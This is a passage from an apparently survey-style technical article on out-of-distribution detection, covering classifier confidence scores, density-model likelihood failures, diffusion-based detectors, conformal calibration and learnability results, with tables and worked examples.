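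Li and colleagues found that networks can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes networks less certain about them. When the researchers compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of hand-checked images from outside the 1,000 classes, the logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also gave striped patterns from the Textures data set the same range of confidences as ordinary ImageNet photographs, so detection was close to chance. A small network trained only on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

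They then tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across the networks and data sets. The top logit, the energy score and the entropy of the softmax output also averaged above 60%, so most unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

One of their tests, on text, is weaker evidence. A language network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so the shift is covariate, and OpenOOD's convention counts accepting these pairs as correct.

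Krumpl and colleagues measured how much individual scores mix the two kinds of uncertainty. They split the in-distribution images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and compared each group with OOD images. The table gives AUROCs across 56 networks. The GRAM score measures how features vary together in shallow and deep layers.

| Score | Wrong vs right answers | OOD vs correctly classified | OOD vs misclassified |
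|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| kNN | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

MSP detects the classifier's mistakes well but is much worse at distinguishing them from unfamiliar images. GRAM does not detect mistakes at all, and its detection of OOD images does not depend on them. The confusion that Li and colleagues describe therefore affects MSP, but not every post-hoc score.

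MSP's sensitivity to both misclassified and OOD images is useful if the system should withhold every unreliable answer, since a misclassified dog and a truck both belong in the reject pile. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) similarly calls for tests that judge a system on ordinary errors and OOD inputs together. But if ambiguous images go to a human labeller and new classes go to an engineer, for example, the operator needs to know which is which.

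### What the features leave out

Scores based on features avoid some of this, but they can only use differences that the network has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then showed it dogs. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

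Three classes are an extreme case, since a network has to learn much more to separate 1,000. To see how much of the problem remains, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on the networks' feature vectors for ImageNet and OOD images, labeled as one or the other. They call this classifier the oracle, because a real detector never sees the OOD images in advance. On the harder data sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. They call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error.

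That term is stronger than the experiment supports, because the oracle draws one flat boundary through the feature space and a curved boundary might do better. But in the comparison of 12 networks, the best of six standard scores still performed worse than the oracle on ImageNet-OOD, so the features contained much more useful information than the scores extracted.

Much of this gap comes from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD data set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse, so an engineer cannot choose the directions without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes a similar problem in programs that learn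 to combine several scores, which lose part of their reported gain when the OOD data set changes.

Even the covariance matrix, which the Mahalanobis score uses to define what is normal, can make detection worse. Li and colleagues gradually replaced it with the identity matrix, which ignores all correlations and differences in spread. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step, even though the matrix described the ImageNet features less and less accurately.

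*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds directly to the paper and finds the same kind of gap elsewhere. Its detector switches off parts of a network and records how the output changes. In 19 test settings, a classifier with access to the OOD labels could use these records to distinguish OOD inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, but no detector without the labels closed the gap.

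He also found a failure caused by how the test was set up. On a set of scanned documents, his detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network had been trained on memos and the detector had been fitted to them as examples of normal inputs. After he removed the memos from training, the same detector reached 0.911 and a plain Mahalanobis score reached 0.937. A poor result may therefore reflect a badly constructed benchmark, and a detector can do well when the features happen to separate the new class.

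In other fields, a trained network may contain little information that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. *MOOD* (2026) tested post-hoc scores on networks that predict properties of materials. Distance-based scores did best, but their average AUROC was only 0.553, even when the best of them was chosen separately for each of 264 settings. Classifiers trained with OOD labels averaged only about 0.54.

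### Remedies that Li and colleagues tested

Combining feature and logit scores helped on Textures but gave no consistent advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM also did not consistently beat MSP and the Mahalanobis score. When unfamiliar images have the same features as familiar ones, they also have the same logits, so a combined score cannot separate them.

Other researchers hoped to detect unfamiliar images using epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data. Engineers can estimate it by training several networks and checking where their predictions differ. But this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though the number of things outside the training set does not. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that more training data made such a detector worse, until it did only about as well as an ordinary network.

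Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests of unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs used in training. It also reduced accuracy on images of known classes whose style or quality had changed. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the loss was more than 10% compared with ordinary training. The network had learned to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of images, including some pictures of cats and trucks. The experiment used one small network design, so the size of the loss may not carry over to ImageNet. Still, an operator who wants blurry dogs classified as dogs should measure the loss before adopting the method.

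A more direct remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else and train it on examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The remedy works when the examples resemble the inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues doubt that this is realistic in fields such as autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar inputs keep changing.

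The last remedy is to use a larger network. This helped, but improvement with size was slow. The largest network tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, learned its features from a huge collection of unlabelled internet images. Its oracle error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%, meaning that even the linear classifier with access to the answers had an AUROC below 0.95.

### Where the scores work

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the other side, and also a new test that the scores fail. It evaluates 21 post-hoc scores on eight ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the FPR95 of the best score for two of them, ResNet-50 and EVA02-L. ResNet-50 is an older design trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while EVA02-L is a large modern network first trained on a much bigger image collection. The first five data sets are the ones OpenOOD uses for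 ImageNet.

| Unfamiliar images | OpenOOD group | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | New | 80.2% | 65.0% |

A system that lets through 1.2% of unfamiliar plants while accepting 95% of ordinary images is useful, whatever its score measures in principle. Across all eight classifiers and 14 older data sets, an average of 31% of unfamiliar images got through, about half the rate Li and colleagues found for logit-based scores. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Rozumnyi and colleagues used stronger networks and chose the best score for each data set after seeing the results, which an operator cannot do.

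EVA02-L also had the advantage of training on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more categories, before it trained on the 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues noticed that networks with this background do much better on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same collection. Such a network has already learned to recognise many of the things it is later supposed to reject, so they are not really unfamiliar to it. This fits the researchers' argument, since a network's features separate the categories it was trained to separate. The researchers also endorse the practical approach this suggests, which is to train on as many classes as possible, including ones the final system will never need to name.

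Some of the remaining errors in the table come from flaws in the benchmarks. The older data sets contain images that do show an ImageNet class, and a detector that accepts them is wrongly marked as failing. On hand-cleaned samples of 11 data sets, the average FPR95 of EVA02-L fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

The choice of score matters less than benchmark rankings suggest, because the rankings depend on how the network was trained. Krumpl and colleagues ran the OpenOOD tests on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. SCALE, which reshapes the features before computing the energy, ranked best overall, but its average rank was only 5.15 out of 21. The combination of score and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Several leading scores did best on the standard version of the network, which their designers had probably used to develop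 them.

The same study helps reconcile two earlier results. Vaze and colleagues had found that more accurate classifiers are better at rejecting unfamiliar images, while Wang and colleagues found the opposite on large data sets. In the 56 networks, detection improved with accuracy up to the standard version's accuracy of 76%, then declined slightly. Krumpl and colleagues blame the decline on training techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These techniques raise accuracy but compress the differences in logits and features that the scores rely on.

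Fi-ImageNet-1k, the last row of the table, consists of mislabelled ImageNet images. A recent project had rechecked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators examined these and found 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish labelled as an electric ray. Because the images were collected in the same way as the rest of ImageNet, a detector cannot recognise them by a difference in style. No classifier got an FPR95 below 64.4% with any of the 21 scores. With 655 images, the sampling error is less than four percentage points. The images are harder than most an operator would meet, though, because people had already checked each one and accepted it as a member of the wrong class.

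### Comparing an image with names

Vision-language models offer a different way to define the known classes. CLIP, an early example, trained on images with captions and learned to turn both into vectors, so that an image lies close to a text that describes it. To build a classifier, an engineer only has to write down the class names. Let $h$ be the vector of the image and $t_c$ the vector of the name of class $c$, both of length one. The score MCM is the softmax idea applied to their similarities:

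$$\text{MCM}(x) = \max_c \frac{a(t_c)}{\sum_{j} a(t_j)}, \qquad a(t) = e^{h^\top t/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is usually 0.01 in these tests, and a low MCM score means an unfamiliar image. Suppose a photograph of a truck has similarities of 0.27 to "cat", 0.24 to "dog" and 0.23 to "horse". Its MCM score is then 0.94, so the truck is accepted as a cat. The model may well be able to recognize trucks, but "truck" is not among the labels it was given.

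NegLabel, another method, adds a list of negative labels $\hat{t}_m$, which are names of things outside the known classes. It computes the share of the total similarity that goes to the known names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(t_c)}{\sum_c a(t_c) + \sum_m a(\hat{t}_m)}$$

If the list includes "truck", with a similarity of 0.30, the share for the known names falls to 0.05 and the program rejects the image. The share stays near one if "truck" and all similar names are missing from the list. The list works much like the extra class that Li and colleagues tested, except that the engineer supplies words instead of pictures.

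NegLabel normally takes its negatives from WordNet, a large English dictionary database, and keeps the words least similar to the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried negatives that resemble the known classes. They asked the language model GPT-5.4 for 20 similar but different things for each ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 names. As a best case, they used the true names of the unfamiliar classes. The table shows the average FPR95 over eight vision-language models.

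| Negative labels | iNaturalist (plants) | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 41.8% | 60.9% | 79.7% |
| WordNet | 1.2% | 44.9% | 74.6% |
| Close relatives from GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.4% | 58.6% |
| Both lists | 5.2% | 40.7% | 58.8% |
| True names | not tested | 5.3% | 13.8% |

With the true names, the best model reached 6.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Its features could therefore separate nearly all of these images once it had the right list of names, so indistinguishable features are not the main obstacle for these models. But the result supports the other half of Li and colleagues' argument, that a detector needs some information about what lies outside the known classes. WordNet's distant words catch plants but miss near relatives of the known classes, while the GPT-5.4 list catches those relatives and misses plants.

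The 58.6% may also be somewhat too high. GPT-5.4 wrote the image descriptions that the annotators consulted to identify the 655 images, so its list may contain the names they chose more often than if people had labelled the images independently.

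## Density models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely

A generative model learns from unlabelled examples to produce new ones like them. Many such models also assign any input a probability density, called its likelihood. A low density should mean that the training data contain little like the input, so it could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Christopher Bishop proposed something like this in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea on images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found that it can fail badly.

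### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is a network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers $z$ and can exactly reverse the step. Training makes the lists for the training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The likelihood of an image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

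The first term is the density of the list under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around the image.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the likelihood of test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. Each image in both sets consists of 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The paper reports bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by 3,072, so a lower figure means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Glow therefore gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, by about 3,300 bits per image on average, although it was trained only on CIFAR-10.

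The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was higher, so a few odd images did not cause this. PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds it, showed the same pattern. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping the training early would not help either. A Glow model of clothing pictures also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. But a model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, as expected, so an operator cannot fix the problem by rejecting the most likely images instead.

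SVHN's advantage came entirely from the volume term, since its Gaussian term was slightly lower than CIFAR-10's. But SVHN still received higher likelihoods when the researchers trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. They attribute this to simple pixel statistics. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Their mathematical argument is, as they acknowledge, a rough approximation, but it predicts that pulling all pixels towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and their test confirmed this. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

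### High density with almost no samples

A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions behaves similarly, with no network involved. Its density is highest at the all-zero point. But a sample's squared distance from that point is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 31.6. About 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0. The all-zero point is $e^{500}$ times as dense as a point at distance 31.6, yet practically no samples fall near it because the region around it has so little volume.

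Suppose the unfamiliar inputs come from a second Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. They lie about 15.8 from zero, and their log-density under the first Gaussian is higher than that of familiar inputs by 375 on average. A likelihood threshold would accept practically all of them. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a general formula for this gap, which other researchers derived in 2022. For familiar data $P$, unfamiliar data $Q$ and a model $p_\theta$,

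$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D(Q\Vert p_\theta) - D(P\Vert p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from a distribution, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Likelihood works as a detector when the left side is clearly positive. In the Gaussian example, $D(Q\Vert p_\theta)$ is 318, $D(P\Vert p_\theta)$ is 0 and the entropy difference is −693, so the left side is −375. Better training could not help, because the model already matches $P$ exactly.

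Researchers disagree about whether this is what happens with images. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports that Lily Zhang and two co-authors argued in 2021 that errors in the trained models were to blame. The Gaussian example shows that likelihood can fail without such errors, but real image models may well have them.

### The missing half of the ratio

Li and colleagues also criticise density models for estimating only $p(x)$, when detection requires the ratio of $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ to $p(x)$.

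Their example has one dimension. Familiar inputs come from $N(0,1)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones from $N(2,1)$. A perfect model of the familiar data gives $x = 2$ and $x = -2$ the same density, so they rank as equally suspicious. But the unfamiliar distribution is 7.4 times as dense as the familiar one at 2, and only 0.0025 times as dense at −2. Ranking inputs by the perfect model's density gives an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking them by the ratio of the two densities gives 0.921. A Gaussian model with its mean moved far to the left fits the familiar data badly, but its AUROC also approaches 0.921 because its density falls steadily as $x$ increases.

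Density also depends on how the inputs are described. If the sides of some squares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a square with side 0.1 has the same probability density as one with side 0.9. If the same squares are described by area, the small one has nine times the density of the large one. The ratio avoids this problem because changing the description multiplies both of its densities by the same factor.

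Li and colleagues looked for the same conflict in images. They trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that fitted the portraits worst were poor detectors. As the fit improved, the AUROC rose at first but eventually fell.

### What each repair assumes

The most direct repair is to train a second model, called a background model, on other images and use the ratio of the two likelihoods. The effects of low-level properties on the two likelihoods then largely cancel. This assumes that the background data resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. In the one-dimensional example, a background model of $N(2,1)$ gives the ideal AUROC of 0.921, but one of $N(-2,1)$ gives 0.079. A variant called likelihood regret needs no background data, but it requires extra training on every input. It briefly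 trains the model further on the test image and measures how much the likelihood rises, on the assumption that it rises more for unfamiliar images.

Another repair corrects for image complexity. Simple images get high likelihoods and also compress into small files, so the corrected score is the image's bits per dimension under the model minus its bits per dimension as a PNG file. Suppose a photograph of a dog takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.5 as a PNG file, and a house number takes 2.4 and 3.8. The scores are −2.0 and −1.4, so the house number, with the higher score, now looks less familiar. PNG compression serves as a background model that needs no training. The method assumes that the unfamiliar images got high likelihoods because they are simple, as measured by PNG compression. It also needs a suitable compressor, which many kinds of data lack.

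Typicality tests reject an input whose likelihood is unusually high as well as one whose likelihood is unusually low. If $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data, the score is

$$S_{\text{typ}}(x) = \left|-\log p(x) - \hat{H}\right|$$

This test catches the all-zero point in the Gaussian example, but it assumes that unfamiliar inputs have likelihoods outside the normal range. Li and colleagues object that likelihood is only one of many ways to judge what is typical. In 1,000 dimensions, the average of a sample's coordinates is nearly always within 0.1 of zero, and the all-zero point is typical by that measure. The point whose coordinates are all 1 passes the likelihood test because it is the usual distance of 31.6 from the origin, but its average is about 32 standard deviations from zero.

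A 2024 method combines likelihood with local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the model's distribution spreads out around an image. A thin region can have high density but contain very little probability, so the method rejects images with a high likelihood and a low local dimension. It assumes that unfamiliar images with high likelihoods lie in such regions. Bomatter and colleagues add that estimating the dimension takes far too much computation for modern flow models.

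Kim and Yoon work on the entropy term in their formula. When they added faint random noise to only the SVHN images, a CIFAR-10 model's likelihood AUROC rose to nearly 1. An operator doesn't know which images are unfamiliar, so their method, SPEM, compares each image with stored training images and adds more noise to less similar images. A separate network, pretrained on a large image collection such as ImageNet, judges the similarity. Kim and Yoon then gave the flow only the noise, without the image, and detection worked about as well. The flow was therefore mostly measuring the amount of noise, and the separate network supplied the information about which images were unfamiliar.

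### The repairs compared

Bomatter and colleagues compared several repairs on the same modern flow models, together with a test of their own, SITN. The table gives AUROCs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
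| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The first row shows the original failure, which both older repairs reduce a lot. Typicality does worse than chance when a CIFAR-10 model is tested on portraits, because the two sets have overlapping likelihoods. The complexity correction fails for the model trained on portraits, and it also spoils the SVHN model's nearly perfect results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Resultant* that repairs designed for the hard pairs often do worse than plain likelihood on the easy ones. They ask that any new method at least match likelihood on every pair.

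SITN runs the flow backwards, from the image to the list $z$, and ignores the likelihood. For a familiar image, the 3,072 values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic tests whether their overall distribution has the right shape, and another tests whether they are correlated with one another. The score is whichever result is more extreme relative to those for familiar images. This is still a typicality test in a broad sense, but it uses these two properties instead of likelihood. It assumes that unfamiliar images disturb at least one of them, which held well for house numbers and less well for portraits shown to the CIFAR-10 model. SITN also flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow does not turn them into values that look like independent Gaussian draws.

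### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures. To use one as a detector, researchers commonly add noise to an image, let the model remove it and measure the error, which should be larger for unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, a large model trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the score. This score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist's plants and animals but failed completely on Textures. The model could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

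*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains how unfamiliar images can even get smaller errors than familiar ones. In a simplified version of its example, familiar images have a value of −1 or 1 in some direction, and unfamiliar ones have 0. With heavy noise, the model cannot tell which of the two values a familiar image started from, so the prediction with the lowest average error is close to 0. The squared error is then about 1 for familiar images and about 0 for unfamiliar ones.

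In this situation, a small change in the noisy input shifts the best prediction most when the input lies near the midpoint. The detector DUO therefore also measures how strongly features inside the network respond to small changes in the input. The theory covers the output of an ideal model, so the choice of an inner layer rests on experiment. DUO selects the layer that best separates familiar images held out from training from rotated and flipped copies of them, which assumes that these copies represent unfamiliar images reasonably well.

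Across 12 pairs of small-image data sets, DUO's average AUROC was 0.897, against 0.838 for the best earlier method. With a model trained on 64-pixel ImageNet images and tested on SVHN and Textures, it reached 0.882, against 0.732. The Diffusion Transformer failed this kind of test, so this is a clear improvement, though with a different model and smaller images. Some pairs remain hard, such as CIFAR-100 and portraits, where a model trained on CIFAR-100 scored 0.544, barely above chance.

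The highest scores also need checking, because differences in image resolution can affect them. DUO and an earlier method, DiffPath, both had an AUROC of 1.000 when a model trained on portraits was shown CIFAR-10 images, which have a different original resolution. Bomatter and colleagues report that in the reverse test, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, DiffPath had an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, which blurs them. The score fell to 0.502 when they shrank the larger images instead.

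*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes generative models as weaker than dedicated discriminative detectors. Li and colleagues suggest why modelling every pixel may be the wrong aim. If the training data contain as many dogs as cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat, an accurate model makes each dog breed 100 times less likely than each cat breed. Dogs would then look less familiar than cats, which doesn't help someone who wants to reject other animals. A detector for that purpose should model only the difference between species.

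*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies diffusion models to feature vectors from several image networks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its method had an AUROC of 0.951 on SVHN and 0.942 on CIFAR-100. An earlier diffusion method that works on pixels had a similar AUROC on SVHN, 0.944, but only 0.560 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs differ from CIFAR-10's mainly in subject. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set, the pixel-based method did better on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.945 compared with 0.806 for the feature-based method.

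## Rejection with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Rejecting inputs by their outlier scores requires a threshold. Conformal inference, a statistical method that works with any score, sets the threshold using a held-out sample of in-distribution inputs. It guarantees how often the system will reject such inputs by mistake.

### Conformal p-values

Engineers set aside $n$ in-distribution inputs that played no part in training the network or the score. These form the calibration set. The program computes their outlier scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and compares a new input's score $s(x)$ with them:

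$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration inputs, and only 2 of them score higher than a photograph of a truck. Its p-value is (1 + 2)/100, or 0.03, so a test at the 5% level rejects it. (In the version that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, low scores mark outliers, so the inequality points the other way.)

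If the new input came from the same distribution as the other 99, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The p-value would then be equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, so the chance that it is 0.05 or less would be exactly 5% without ties, and ties could only lower that chance.

This argument requires the 100 inputs to be exchangeable, which means every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Calibration images that the network also trained on are not exchangeable with new ones, because networks usually score their training images as more familiar. The test would reject too many new images. The guarantee can also fail if the calibration scans come from one hospital and the new ones from another.

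The guarantee limits how often the test rejects in-distribution inputs, but it doesn't ensure that the test catches OOD inputs. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, a random score would satisfy the guarantee and catch only 5% of OOD inputs. A real score can do worse. Glow gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, so a calibrated test that rejects unlikely images would reject 5% of CIFAR-10 images and fewer than 5% of house numbers.

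The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all in-distribution inputs. The test could reject every input from a class that makes up 1% of the total, as long as it rejected only about 4% of the rest.

### Relying on one calibration set

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but an operator usually has only one. For a test at level $\alpha$ with a continuous score, the true false-alarm rate follows a $\text{Beta}(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$ distribution across calibration sets, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 99 calibration inputs and a level of 5%, the rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in ten gives a rate above 8%. With 1,999 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

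Bates and colleagues show how to raise the p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The higher p-values make the test miss more outliers.

When OOD inputs are rare, most rejected inputs can still be in-distribution, as in the earlier example with 10,000 inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the in-distribution share of the rejected inputs, called the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and rejects the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. This limit can fail under some kinds of dependence between p-values, and conformal p-values depend on each other because they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps their false discovery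 rate below $\alpha$, again on average over calibration sets.

The procedure needs a larger calibration set, though. To flag 100 of the 10,000 inputs at a target of 10%, it needs p-values of 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 calibration inputs. With 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

Other standard procedures fail because the p-values share a calibration set. Fisher's combination test pools the p-values of a batch to decide whether it contains any outliers. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test meant to raise false alarms on 5% of clean batches does so on 20.5%. Bates and colleagues derive a correction for this test.

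### Limiting the error rate among answers

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method uses held-out data to control the selective risk. It needs labels for the held-out inputs because it counts the classifier's mistakes.

For a given confidence threshold, suppose that the system answers $a$ of the held-out inputs and gets $e$ of them wrong. The observed error rate $e/a$ could be low by luck, so the method computes an upper bound $b$ from the binomial distribution:

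$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{a}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{a-j} = \delta$$

If the true error rate were $b$, the chance of seeing $e$ or fewer errors would be $\delta$. With 1,000 answers, no errors and $\delta = 0.001$, the bound $b$ is about 0.7%.

The method then searches for a threshold whose bound is just below the target. With 25,000 held-out images, a binary search tries 15 thresholds, each with a bound that could be wrong. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, so the method computes each bound with $\delta/15$ in place of $\delta$. All 15 bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This guarantee applies to any confidence score, but with a poor one the search may find no threshold that meets the target.

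On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and a similar number to test it. They set $\delta$ to 0.001 and used the top softmax probability of a ResNet-50 as the confidence score. With a target error of 2%, the network answered on 59% of images and had a measured error of 1.9%, counting an answer as right if the true class was among its top five. When only the top class counted, it answered on 26% of images at the same target.

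The proof requires independent draws from one distribution. Suppose this system instead receives 9,000 ordinary ImageNet images and 1,000 images of things outside the 1,000 classes. It answers about 5,340 of the ordinary images and gets about 101 wrong. If 20% of the unfamiliar images also pass the threshold, they add 200 answers, all wrong, and the error rate rises to 5.4%. The 2% guarantee no longer applies, because the observed errors came from a distribution without such images. Covariate shift, such as blurrier photographs, can have the same effect if it leads the classifier to make confident mistakes more often.

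### When OOD detection can be learned at all

Neither method guarantees that OOD inputs will be caught. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect them from in-distribution examples alone. They give the learner a collection of possible pairs of distributions, each with one familiar distribution and one OOD distribution. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm gets close to the lowest achievable error for every pair in the collection, at a rate that depends only on the number of training examples.

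The first result is that detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair, because familiar and OOD inputs overlap in some pairs. Suppose half of familiar inputs are type A and half are type B, while half of OOD inputs are type B and half are type C. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, accepting type B adds $\alpha/2$ to the error rate and rejecting it adds $(1-\alpha)/2$. When 10% of inputs are OOD, the learner should accept type B, which adds 0.05 to the error rate instead of 0.45. When 90% are OOD, it should reject type B. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can get close to the best error in both.

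This argument depends on the share of OOD inputs being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that the learner knows that share, and under their definition overlap does not always prevent learning.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. They may be spread over the whole interval or take only a million scattered values, with OOD inputs in the gaps. A thousand examples would look much the same in both cases, yet the learner should accept a new value between them in the first case and usually reject it in the second. With a larger training set, the learner could distinguish these two cases, but it still could not distinguish the first from a case with a trillion scattered values.

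*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the paper, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. It also shows that for detectors built from fully connected networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. A learner can then succeed by accepting only inputs it has already seen, since it will eventually have seen nearly all the familiar ones. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about $10^{7398}$ of CIFAR-10's size, so this doesn't help in practice.

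More useful conditions restrict the distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri also ask whether detection becomes learnable if the learner may keep drawing examples until it has enough, with no limit fixed in advance. Their results all assume that familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap:

| Further assumption | Learnable without a fixed limit | Learnable with a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
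| Minimum distance between familiar and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| Limit on how abruptly the density of either distribution changes | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| Convex familiar region (no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Convex familiar region, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

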